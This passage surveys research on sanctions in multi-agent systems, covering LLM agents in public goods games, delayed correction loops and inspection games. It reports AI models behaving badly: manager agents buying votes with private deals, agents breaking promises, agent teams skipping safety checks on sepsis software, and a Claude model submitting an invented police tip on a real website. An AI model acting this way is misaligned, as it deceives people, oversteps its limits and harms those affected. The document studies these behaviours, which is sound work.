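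Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. Most people at first preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds 92.9% had moved to the sanctioning group, where both punishment and rewards were available. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20 and used punishment 1.66 times as often as rewards. This is good evidence that people will accept an institution that can punish them once they have seen the alternative, but weaker evidence about software, which may lack the anger or sense of fairness that makes people pay to punish strangers.

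### Agents that learn from other agents' sanctions

Programmers can give software agents an inclination to enforce norms. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Eugene Vinitsky, Raphael Köster and colleagues study agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds where any agent can penalise another. All agents can see each penalty and what the penalised agent had been doing. Each agent trains a classifier on these examples to predict which behaviour the group disapproves of, then receives a small internal reward for penalising in line with the prediction.

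That internal reward offsets what an agent loses by punishing, so the second-order problem largely disappears. Agents with the classifier were better at settling on a shared norm and sustaining cooperation than agents without it. However, the classifier learns whatever the group punishes, which may include harmless or even useful behaviour. In an open system, the approach also depends on owners installing a module that mostly benefits other people's agents.

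### Language models as peer enforcers

Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the Gürerk experiment for language models. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, and in each round they chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. An agent could spend 1 token to give another agent 1 token as a reward, or to take away 3 as punishment. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and better ones have since replaced them.

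Rewards in this game only transfer tokens between agents, but every token spent on punishment destroys four in total. An agent's average payoff should therefore be 40 + 0.6 × its average contribution, minus the tokens destroyed by punishment. Comparing this with the reported payoffs gives the last column.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Punishments per reward | Tokens lost to punishment, per agent per round |
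|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 | 10.6 |

Llama's agents contributed as much as people do, but GPT-4o's earned more because they hardly punished. In a single run, the o3-mini agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. Piedrahita and colleagues stress that models trained for reasoning often cooperated less than conventional ones. For o1-mini, 69% of contributions were a quarter of the endowment or less. For someone choosing an enforcement scheme, the cost of punishment seems as important as how much agents contribute.

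Studies closer to the original Fehr and Gächter game are more discouraging. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open-weight models in groups of four. Adding punishment lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in two that never bought any. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since falling contributions could also provoke punishment.

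Teo found smaller falls, of 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, in all six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Three sizes tended to punish agents that had contributed more, while the largest leaned towards punishing low contributors. The punishment of high contributors doesn't look like revenge, because an agent's punishments were almost unrelated to those it had received in the previous round, and in two of the three sizes the pattern appeared in round 1. Teo warns that the targeting varied a good deal with the wording of the prompt.

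The comparison with people is limited because punishment may have had less room to raise the agents' contributions. Without punishment, human contributions fall to about 3 tokens, whereas Teo's agents were still contributing 8 to 16 at the end, and seven of Bin Tareaf's eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start. That could explain why punishment brought little gain, but not why contributions fell.

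Models also differ in how readily they punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), GPT-4o agents without assigned personalities punished every time. *Outraged AI* (2025) examined models as observers who could pay to punish an unfair split between two others, and concluded that the models put emotion ahead of cost. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better for it, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

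The same paper recounts a test of Axelrod's ideas by Horiguchi and colleagues, whose language-model agents developed metanorms of their own. But when the prompt made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheating were punished for disrupting order. So the usual difficulty with language models is that they punish too much or punish the wrong agents, rather than that too few of them punish. An owner would need to test the specific model before giving it the power to fine others.

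### Giving one agent the power to punish

A central enforcer can also be an agent. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put five agents in a public goods game and made one of them the manager. Only the manager could see individual contributions, and it had 10 tokens a round for punishment and 10 for rewards. They report that once a manager could punish, Grok 3's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100% and Qwen Plus's rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%.

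Much of that improvement may have nothing to do with punishment. The agents without a manager could not talk to each other, while those with one could. In a separate experiment, communication without any manager brought Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%. A fairer comparison comes from groups of mixed models that could talk in both conditions. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99% to 100%. Without one, it fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen and hardly moved in the mix that didn't. So the manager did help, mainly where there were agents that peer pressure alone could not hold. (Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, which is generous.)

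The experiments also produced some familiar abuses of office:

- When the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals for votes. Claude and Qwen had been doing so already, and GPT-4o never did.
- When agents could not see who had punished them or why, three models that had been completely honest about their contributions began to break promises in 2% to 4% of cases.
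- Groups made up of a single model never voted out their first manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48.

The small differences in honesty may be noise, given five trials per condition and no measure of variance. The election results are harder to dismiss as noise, and they suggest that the agents an enforcer oversees should not be the only ones who check its power. The service's owner could rotate the enforcer role on a fixed schedule and publish each sanction with its reasons.

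### Diffusion of responsibility

Second-order free riding is a problem among selfish agents, but agents that share a goal can also neglect enforcement because each one treats it as somebody else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders at emergencies.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost under $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

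Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A small gap on one task therefore does not guarantee a small gap on another.

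In transcripts from the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. In a regression, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference in safety between single agents and teams. The link was much weaker on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation.

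Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. Reporting may have been unreliable because the manager could read the files but not edit them. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped considerably on most models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked best. It matched single agents on the sepsis task, and came close on the news task for every model but one.

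No agent in these teams imposed sanctions, so the study is only indirect evidence about who should run a sanction loop. When every agent is responsible for enforcement, it may not get done, even if none of them has a reason to shirk. An agent assigned to enforce also needs the means to act. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

### Writing the duty to enforce into an agent

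Yan and colleagues show how to build an agent that can judge and sanction others. They start from a common design in which an agent has beliefs, desires, and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Many earlier agents of this kind discarded any plan that broke a norm, and at least one automatically sanctioned others for every violation. Yan and colleagues add an engine inside the agent that reads norms and sanction rules as separate statements. The agent can therefore recognise a violation and consider the circumstances before deciding whether to sanction it.

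Their example program, whose emergency exception came up earlier, also requires agents to enforce its rules. When Alice misses her deadline without an excuse, the program creates a fine, and Bob has two seconds to apply it. If he doesn't, a second rule removes him from the system. This implements Axelrod's metanorm in a few lines of code, except that the program names the agent who must punish, so Bob cannot leave the punishment to other witnesses.

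The computing service could use the same device to guard against a failed enforcer. It would pay an auditor from the agents' fees and require the auditor to publish its results by the end of each round. If the auditor missed the deadline, a standby would take over and receive the fee. Something has to carry out the replacement, and it would be best to make that step automatic because every chain of enforcers has to end somewhere. (The governance graph in *Institutional AI*, which a later section examines, also relies on a central engine.) Other agents could still report overruns they notice, but the auditor would check each report before anyone paid a fine.

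## Tuning the strength and timing of correction

Now that the computing service has an auditor, a fine and somebody to impose it, its owner still has to decide how far to tighten sanctions when conduct gets worse and how soon to relax them when it improves. If the owner adjusts even a fine of the right size too forcefully in response to outdated figures, the whole population's conduct can swing back and forth.

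### A loop that acts on old figures

The simplest model of a delayed loop follows one number, the deviation x from the target:

x(t+1) = x(t) − β x(t−δ)

Each round, the loop subtracts a correction from the current deviation to get the next one. The correction is the gain, β, times the deviation from δ rounds earlier. With β = 0.3, the loop subtracts 30% of that earlier deviation.

Suppose the owner of the computing service adds 2 credits to the fine for each percentage point of excess load, and the agents cut their load by 0.15 percentage points for each extra credit. Then β is their product, 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. The owner chooses only the first number. If new software makes the agents twice as responsive, β rises to 0.6 even though the rules haven't changed.

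The deviation dies out only if β is above zero and below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). Itkin (2026) proves this as a special case of a larger model in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. At the upper limit, the deviation oscillates at a constant amplitude, advancing by an angle θ each round. The change from one round to the next then has an amplitude 2 sin(θ/2) times that of the deviation. That change is the correction, so β = 2 sin(θ/2). The change runs 90° + θ/2 ahead of the deviation, while a correction based on figures δ rounds old runs 180° − δθ ahead of it. These angles must be equal, so θ = 180°/(2δ + 1), and substituting this into β = 2 sin(θ/2) gives the limit.

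| Delay δ (rounds) | Gain must stay below | Largest gain with no overshoot | Length of one full swing at the limit (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.067 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.035 | 42 |

The third column, which comes from the same equation, gives the gain below which a constant deviation shrinks to zero without crossing it. When there is any delay, an owner who wants no overshoot therefore has to keep the gain to about a quarter of the limit. The last column helps diagnose delays. For example, if violations rise and fall about every 22 rounds, a delay of around five rounds is a plausible cause.

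### Two runs by hand

The arithmetic is easier to follow with load than with the share of violators, because load can fall below its target while the number of violators stops at zero. At the set point of 10 violators, the service's load is 2,050 units. Suppose load has been 10% above that for several rounds and the delay is two rounds. With β = 0.3, the first three corrections are each 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points, so the deviation falls to 7%, 4% and then 1%. The fourth correction is based on the outdated 7% deviation, so the new deviation is 1 − 0.3 × 7 = −1.1%.

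| Round | Deviation with β = 0.3 (%) | Deviation with β = 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −15.6 |
| 5 | −2.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | −2.3 | 12.9 |
| 8 | −1.6 | 21.5 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 21.2 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| 11 | 0.4 | −6.3 |
| 12 | 0.6 | −23.3 |
| 13 | 0.6 | −32.0 |

The first run overshoots a little and settles. The second run looks better after one round because it has removed four fifths of the problem, but two more full-strength corrections are still on the way. Its swings then grow to −15.6, 21.5 and −32.0.

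A negative deviation means that agents use less than the norm allows. At −32%, the average agent uses about 7 of its 10 units, so jobs go undone while machines stand idle. This is easy to miss because audits don't flag agents for using too little. The loop then relaxes its sanctions, again too late, and the load rises to 21.5% above target, well past what the machines can carry.

In a real system, the swings would eventually stop growing because load can't fall below zero and fines can't be negative. The linear model shows when a small deviation starts to grow, but not how large the swings become.

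### Where the delay comes from

Detection is only part of the delay. The cumulative-sum detector takes 5.8 rounds on average to detect that violations have doubled. If a reviewer then needs one round to confirm the alarm and the agents' owners need two to change their software, the total delay is about nine rounds and the limit on the gain is 0.165.

Averaging also adds delay, but less than waiting does. If the owner bases corrections on the average deviation over the last W rounds, the limit is 2W sin²(π/2W), which is about 0.49 for ten rounds and 0.20 for 25. The limit is only 0.15 for a single reading ten rounds old. Averaging has a higher limit because the recent rounds partly make up for the old ones.

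Delays can be far longer outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company names no organisations and describes the real-world impact as minimal. Press reports give details of a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model invented an eyewitness account of an unsolved murder, the notification email went to spam, and Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

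A loop that made one correction a day from figures 72 days old would need a gain below 0.022 to remain stable, and at that limit each full oscillation would last 290 days. The 72-day delay comes from one incident and may not be typical. In that incident, the evidence was in Anthropic's logs, so the delay was the time it took to find it.

### Constant pressure and the memory of past violations

Both hand-traced runs assume that nothing keeps pushing the agents away from the target. If rising demand instead adds 1.5 percentage points to the load every round, a loop with β = 0.3 settles with the load 5% too high, because the correction there (0.3 × 5 = 1.5) equals the increase. The car on the hill showed the same limitation of proportional correction. Doubling the gain would halve the remaining error, but delay limits how high the owner can set the gain. The error can't fall below about 2.4%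 with a delay of two rounds, or about 10% with a delay of ten.

Integral control, or correction by accumulated record, removes the remaining error. The owner keeps a running total of past deviations and adds a second correction, in this example 0.05 times that total. While the load is above target, both the total and this correction grow. The loop can settle only when the deviation is zero. The total is then 30, which gives a correction of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

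When the extra demand stops, the load is on target, but the record still stands at 30, so the loop keeps cutting the load by 1.5 points a round. The load stays below target for ten rounds. For the record to return to zero, the shortfalls must exceed later excesses by 30 points in total.

Two remedies are to let the record expire or to cap it. The table compares them at a delay of two rounds, with β = 0.3 throughout.

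| Correction | Excess load while demand is rising (%) | Deepest shortfall after demand stops rising (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| With a record that never expires | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| With a record that loses 10% a round | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| With a record capped at 20 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

Expiry and caps each bring back some of the error the record was meant to remove. This is a good tradeoff for the computing service, because its tolerance band already allows some excess and holding every agent below its quota for ten rounds would be hard to justify.

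Some of the sanctions discussed earlier contain an implicit record. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's rule raises a fine after bad steps and lowers it after good ones, so the current fine is a running total of past steps and needs a cap too.

### Expiry and thresholds for individual agents

The same problem arises in a single agent's record. Even a fully compliant agent collects about four false flags in 1,000 rounds. If flags never expire, a service that charges more for each past flag will eventually treat its longest-standing compliant customers as repeat offenders.

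Suppose each flag adds 1 to an agent's record and the record shrinks by 10% every round. An agent that overruns every round then has an average record of 1.8, while a compliant agent averages 0.04. Gradual expiry separates the two well, and it avoids a fixed reset date when every agent could start violating again with a clean record.

The service might suspend an agent whose record reaches 2, which takes at least three flags in fairly quick succession. If it lifted the suspension as soon as the record fell below 2, an agent with a record of exactly 2 would be back after one round. A separate threshold of 0.5 for lifting the suspension, which engineers call hysteresis, would keep that agent out for 14 rounds.

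Separate thresholds for raising and lowering sanctions also make sense when the sanctions affect everybody. The owner could raise all fines when the estimated share of violators passes 8% and return them to normal once it drops below 4%. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) proves that the time between two switches is at least the gap between the thresholds divided by the measured quantity's maximum rate of change. If the estimate moves by at most one percentage point a round, this four-point gap guarantees at least four rounds between switches.

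Their proof assumes a quantity that changes smoothly, but a count of flags changes in whole steps. In a single round, each extra flag shifts the estimate by 2.8 points, so two extra flags could move it across the whole gap by chance. Averaging over 25 rounds reduces the chance variation to about 0.9 points, but it also lowers the limit on the gain. The lower threshold also keeps the higher fines in place after conduct has improved, which expiry was meant to prevent. The gap should therefore be just wide enough to cover the noise.

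The tolerance band also keeps noise from triggering corrections, but it does not prevent instability when the gain is too high. With β = 0.8, a delay of two rounds and a band of 3 points on either side, a deviation of 2 triggers no correction, but a deviation of 10 still causes growing swings.

### Delayed verification among language models

Itkin's paper concerns a different kind of correction, in which verifiers try to stop false claims from spreading among language-model agents. An agent's error is the difference between its belief and the truth. In every round, the agent moves towards its neighbours' beliefs and receives a correction proportional to its error δ rounds ago. Faulty agents apply a constant push away from the truth, and a few agents with verified evidence always believe the truth.

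If influence between neighbours is mutual and equally strong in both directions, this network splits mathematically into independent copies of a simple loop:

x(t+1) = a x(t) − β x(t−δ)

The new factor a is the share of a deviation that would remain after one round without any delayed correction. When a is just below 1, deviations hardly fade by themselves, and the limit on β is close to the one in the table above. The limit is higher when deviations fade faster. At a delay of two rounds it is (√(a² + 4) − a)/2, which gives 0.78 for a = 0.5, compared with 0.618 as a approaches 1. If the agents' steps towards one another are not too large, the copy that fades most slowly sets the limit for the whole network.

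Delayed communication between agents also reduces how strongly the verifier can correct them without causing instability. If agents see their neighbours' beliefs as late as the verifier does, the combined strength of mutual influence and correction must stay below the limit. At a delay of two rounds, an influence strength of 0.74 exceeds that limit even without a verifier. By analogy, sanctions may need to be weaker in a population whose members copy one another's past conduct than in one whose members decide independently.

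These results are proved for the linear model. A simulation in which correction levels off for large errors agreed with them. For delays of one, two and three rounds, persistent swings appeared at the first tested gain above the predicted limit.

The evidence about actual language models is much more limited. In one experiment, six open models estimated answers to eight numeric questions. Outside code calculated a suggested correction from the true answer and each agent's estimate, and the agents were prompted to follow both this suggestion and their peers. The gain was 0.5, which is below the limit of 2 when the code used the current estimate but above the limit of 0.285 when it used one from five rounds earlier. In five of the six models, errors swung significantly more with the older estimate. For Qwen3.6-35B, the typical swing was nearly five times as large. The sixth model, Mistral-Nemo,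 showed the same pattern less clearly.

The prompt told the agents to apply the correction, so the experiment shows that language models can pass on a delayed signal, but not that their ordinary response to criticism follows the same equation. Itkin also calls the comparison exploratory, because the original plan was to analyse only runs in which estimates moved by at least a minimum amount, and two models had no such runs at the short lag. Each run had only 22 states, too few to tell whether the swings would have lasted.

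A second experiment came closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents discussed each of 400 factual questions alongside four peers that always gave wrong answers, and a verifier saw answers that were either current or five rounds old. The experiment measured how much the share of wrong agents varied over the second half of each discussion. But the agents often declined to answer, which is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how one counts these abstentions, the average change in variability with the five-round delay lies anywhere between −0.21 and +0.21 on one set of questions and between −0.14 and +0.13 on the other. The study therefore cannot determine whether delay made factual errors more or less variable.

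An earlier version of the paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, made stronger claims. Its abstract stated that experiments on five models confirmed the oscillations, and that factual answering eliminates them because truth acts as a boundary that errors cannot cross. The September revision withdraws the second claim with a counterexample. In it, a quantity that can't fall below zero is corrected with a delay of one round, a gain of 1 and a maximum correction of 2, while a constant push raises it by 1 each round. Starting from zero, it runs 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, and then repeats. This matters for sanctions because the share of agents in violation can't fall below zero either. Without pressure, violations in such a model would fall to zero and stay there, but with persistent pressure they can keep returning in waves.

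### Agents that respond to a late regulator

The paper cites a related study in which agents decide for themselves whether to violate. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Itkin lets x be the share of agents that defy an institution. Defiance brings an advantage a and, if the institution punishes, a cost C. The share changes according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) [a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

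where p is the probability of punishment, which rises with the share of defiant agents that the institution observed Δ time units ago. (Here a is a payoff, unlike the fading factor in the verification model.) The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everybody behaves alike. Punishment follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at low and high levels of defiance and steep around a threshold. A parameter k sets how sharply the institution switches from tolerance to punishment.

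The population is in balance at the share x\* where the expected punishment cancels the advantage, so that p(x\*) = a/C. Without delay, this balance is always stable against small disturbances. With delay, it is stable only up to

Δc = π / (2 C x\*(1 − x\*) p′(x\*))

where p′ is the steepness of the curve at the balance. At that point a Hopf bifurcation occurs, which is the onset of self-sustained cycles. Itkin proves that for every S-shaped curve of the type in the model, these cycles start small and grow gradually as the delay increases. This differs from the linear model, whose swings grow without limit.

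In both models, however, the loop becomes unstable when the gain multiplied by the delay is too large. In the second model, the gain is C x\*(1 − x\*) p′(x\*), and the product must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. The simple loop has nearly the same limit when the delay is long; at ten rounds, it is 1.5. If detection takes twice as long, the owner should halve the strength of the response. Sharp thresholds are also risky because a steep curve means a high gain near the threshold.

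Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network, with 50 runs for each combination of delay and agent type. Fixed agents choose actions with the same probabilities whatever happens. Reactive agents defy the institution whenever its latest alarm signal is low. Learning agents keep running estimates of how well each action has worked in each situation. The table shows the share of runs in which more than 40% of agents were defiant at some point in the second half of the run.

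| Delay (steps) | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents show the effect of delay most clearly, because they were stable in every run without it and became unstable when it was the only change. They exploit each period when the alarm is low, and the punishment arrives after they have all changed their behaviour. Learning agents remember earlier punishments, which restrains them when the alarm is low. Fixed agents can't oscillate, but their stability is no use to a regulator because sanctions can't improve their behaviour.

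The learning agents did better when the response was more gradual. At a delay of 15 steps, 16% of runs crossed the 40% line with the most gradual response, compared with 64% with the sharpest. At a delay of six steps, 32% of runs crossed the line when only the agents learned, and 20% did when the regulator also learned from equally old information. With 50 runs per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

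The order of the three types seems more reliable than the exact percentages. It held in a denser network and for cutoffs from 30% to 50%, although at a delay of 20 the reactive figure ranged from 100% to 64% depending on the cutoff. None of the agents was a language model. An agent that starts each round with no memory of past sanctions might behave like the reactive type, which is a reason to include an agent's own sanction record in its prompt, but the study didn't test this. (Cycles can also arise without any delay, when agents and inspectors adapt to each other's strategies.)

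### A shared stability budget

A real owner changes several things at once: fines, the audit rate, who is under suspension, perhaps the software that makes the decisions. Eslami and Yu study a single AI agent inside a control loop that can adjust its controller's settings, switch between controllers, call outside tools and rearrange its own workflow. Their main result works like a budget. Let γ be the rate at which deviations die out when the agent changes nothing. Each kind of change uses up part of γ, and so does delay. The system is certain to be stable if

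γ > adaptation + redesign + delay + switching + reconfiguration

where each term grows with the speed, length or frequency of the thing it names. The switching term, for instance, is ln ν/τ, where τ is the average time between switches and ν is how much a switch can increase the measure of deviation.

In one of their simulations, γ is 0.609. Slow adaptation reduces this margin by 0.120, a delay of 0.03 seconds by 0.075, and a switch every four seconds on average by 0.197. That leaves 0.217, and the system settles. In the other, the reductions from faster adaptation, longer delay and more frequent switching add up to more than eight times γ, and the system diverges.

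The theorem guarantees stability when the balance is positive but doesn't establish what happens when it is negative, and the two runs are too far apart to show where stability ends. Eslami and Yu therefore go too far when they conclude from these runs that a negative balance is a reliable early sign of instability. The constants would also be hard to obtain for a sanction loop, since nobody knows in advance how quickly deviations die out among agents that other people have built.

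Changes that are harmless separately can together exhaust the margin. For example, one team at the computing service might shorten the interval between fine adjustments while another adds a second check that delays every sanction, each after confirming that its own change is safe. Eslami and Yu point out that when different agents control different terms, no agent can verify the condition alone, so the agents need either a shared budget or a supervisor, but they leave the multi-agent case to future work.

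Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey ways to use a language model in the control of physical and networked systems. They favour having a conventional controller with proven stability run the fast loop, while the language model occasionally adjusts that controller's targets, limits or gains. Engineers can then treat the model's faults as familiar ones: a slow answer is a delay, a failed call leaves the last setting in force, and a plausible but wrong answer is a disturbance.

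If the fast loop can absorb disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the combined system should stay within a range that widens with the size of the errors and the time between model calls. Du and Chan call this a template, not a theorem, and identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The assumption of bounded errors is doubtful for sanctions unless ordinary code enforces the bound, because one wrong answer could suspend every agent. In the computing service, a language model could propose a new gain every hundred rounds or so, while ordinary code computed each fine and rejected any setting outside a fixed range.

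## Checking whether the population settles, cycles or collapses

A population can be unstable even when its sanction loop has the right fine, a safe gain and an accurate monitor, because its members react to one another. Agents copy behavior that brings higher rewards, and enforcers work harder when they find more violations. The swings in the previous section came from late corrections, but these can occur even when corrections are immediate.

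### The inspection game

Suppose the computing service hires inspectors that decide for themselves whether to audit an agent. An audit costs the inspector 1 credit, catching an overrun earns it 20 credits, and audits never make mistakes. F is the fine.

| | Inspector audits | Inspector doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent overruns | Agent 5 − F, inspector 19 | Agent 5, inspector 0 |
| Agent complies | Agent 0, inspector −1 | Agent 0, inspector 0 |

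As in the content-posting system described earlier, full compliance can't last, because inspectors stop auditing when there are no violations to find. In the only equilibrium, some agents overrun, some are audited, and neither side gains by changing. When a share x of agents overrun, an audit earns 20x − 1 credits on average, which is zero at x = 5%. When inspectors audit a share y of agents and the fine is F credits, an overrun earns 5 − yF on average, which is zero at y = 5/F. A fine of 25 credits therefore leads to an audit rate of 20%. Raising the fine to 50 halves the audit rate to 10% and leaves violations at 5%.

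Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat an opponent's behavior as a fixed probability, like the weather. The chance of rain doesn't depend on who goes out without an umbrella, but police enforce the law more when more drivers speed, so a driver can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may reduce violations at first, but argues that the police then notice and enforce less, and violations return to their old level. Making obedience more attractive fails for the same reason.

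| Change | Audit rate | Agents in violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine of 25 credits) | 0.20 | 5% |
| Fine of 50 credits | 0.10 | 5% |
| Compliance worth 2 credits more | 0.12 | 5% |
| Audits cost 0.5 credits | 0.20 | 2.5% |
| A catch earns 40 credits | 0.20 | 2.5% |

The agents' payoffs determine the audit rate, and the inspectors' payoffs determine the violation rate. The content-posting system relies on this when it sets its reward for catching a bad post. Even if some agents gain more from an overrun than others, the violation rate doesn't fall, because inspectors adjust the audit rate until 5% of agents find overrunning worthwhile.

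In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis answered models that had reached other conclusions by showing that two more elaborate versions of the game, one with incomplete information on both sides, gave the original result. However, the argument requires inspectors that can audit as often as they like. When inspectors are already auditing as many agents as they can, larger fines do reduce violations. Suppose they can audit only 40 agents a round, a fifth of the population. With a fine of 20 credits, an overrun costs at most 4 credits on average, so every agent overruns. Raising the fine to 30 credits brings violations down to 5%.

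### Committing to an audit rate

The more useful solution is to prevent inspectors from relaxing their audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector that announces its inspection probability and commits to it, for instance by using a roulette wheel whose odds anyone can verify. With a fine of 25 credits and a binding audit rate of 0.21, an agent loses 0.25 credits on average by overrunning, so no agent gains from it. A larger fine then saves money on audits, as Becker expected, because a fine of 50 credits requires a rate only just above 0.1.

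An inspector under this commitment keeps auditing agents it expects to find innocent. If it were paid by results, it would lose about 42 credits a round and want to stop, so it needs a flat fee and a duty to audit. The computing service already works this way as long as its owner keeps the audit rate at 0.2. If the owner sees few flags and cuts the audit budget, the commitment ends and the owner is playing the inspection game.

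The paper also shows how a commitment can run out. Its inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other side complies while any inspections remain and starts violating once the last one is used. A fixed probability of inspection in every period avoids this, because no inspection is ever known to be the last.

### Why adaptive agents circle the equilibrium

Real agents and inspectors are unlikely to calculate an equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, examine what happens when they learn by copying. At each step, one agent and one inspector compare their earnings with those of a random peer, and may switch to the peer's behaviour if it earned more. In a very large population this gives

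dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − yF) / Δ

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(rx − k) / (αΔ)

where g is the gain from a violation, r the reward for a catch, k the cost of an audit, α the number of inspectors per agent, and Δ a constant that sets the speed. Violations grow while the audit rate is below g/F, and audits grow while violations are above k/r. The population therefore goes round the equilibrium without getting closer to it. Averaged over a full cycle, violations equal k/r whatever the fine.

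If the owner of a system with 200 agents and 20 inspectors, at the equilibrium for a fine of 25 credits, doubles the fine, then by these equations violations fall to about 2.6% while the inspectors cut back, then climb to about 8.5%, and the cycle repeats. Violations still average 5%, but the peaks now exceed the 8% upper limit of the owner's tolerance band. Ishikawa and Fontanari found a more extreme version in an example where half the citizens were criminals at the start. Crime peaked at close to 100% with very large penalties, higher than with penalties barely above the gain from crime.

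If each agent compares itself with another about once a round, the cycle in the computing service lasts a little over 40 rounds. A loop with a ten-round delay also swings about every 42 rounds at its stability limit, so you can't tell the cause from the length of the cycle. A better test is to hold the audit rate slightly above g/F for a while, which will stop swings caused by the inspectors' choices but not those caused by late adjustments to the fine.

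Ishikawa and Fontanari nevertheless think that penalties matter, because real populations are finite and chance can push them off the cycle. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors 100,000 times for each setting. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large, because the cycle then passes so close to zero crime that a small random fluctuation eliminates the last criminals. It also died out when the penalty was just above the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

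The simulation's copying rule weakens this reply to Tsebelis. Citizens can only copy one another, so once nobody commits a crime, nobody can start again. In an open system, a newcomer may restart violations by overrunning its quota. When inspectors are extremely scarce, the penalty has no influence, and the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below k/r. If it starts below, inspectors stop inspecting first and crime takes over.

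The cycles persist when a model adds people who neither commit crimes nor inspect. *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (2013) places criminals, inspectors and ordinary citizens on a spatial network. When inspection costs and the temptation to commit crime are small or intermediate, each group can displace one of the others in turn, and crime keeps breaking out.

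### Populations that share a resource

Cycles can also arise without inspectors, when agents' behaviour changes the resource they depend on. Joshua Weitz and colleagues described an "oscillating tragedy of the commons" in 2016. Lin and Weitz (2019) explain the sequence in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*. When the resource is plentiful, taking more than their share benefits agents, so restraint disappears and the resource declines. Once it is depleted, restraint is advantageous again, the resource recovers, and overuse returns.

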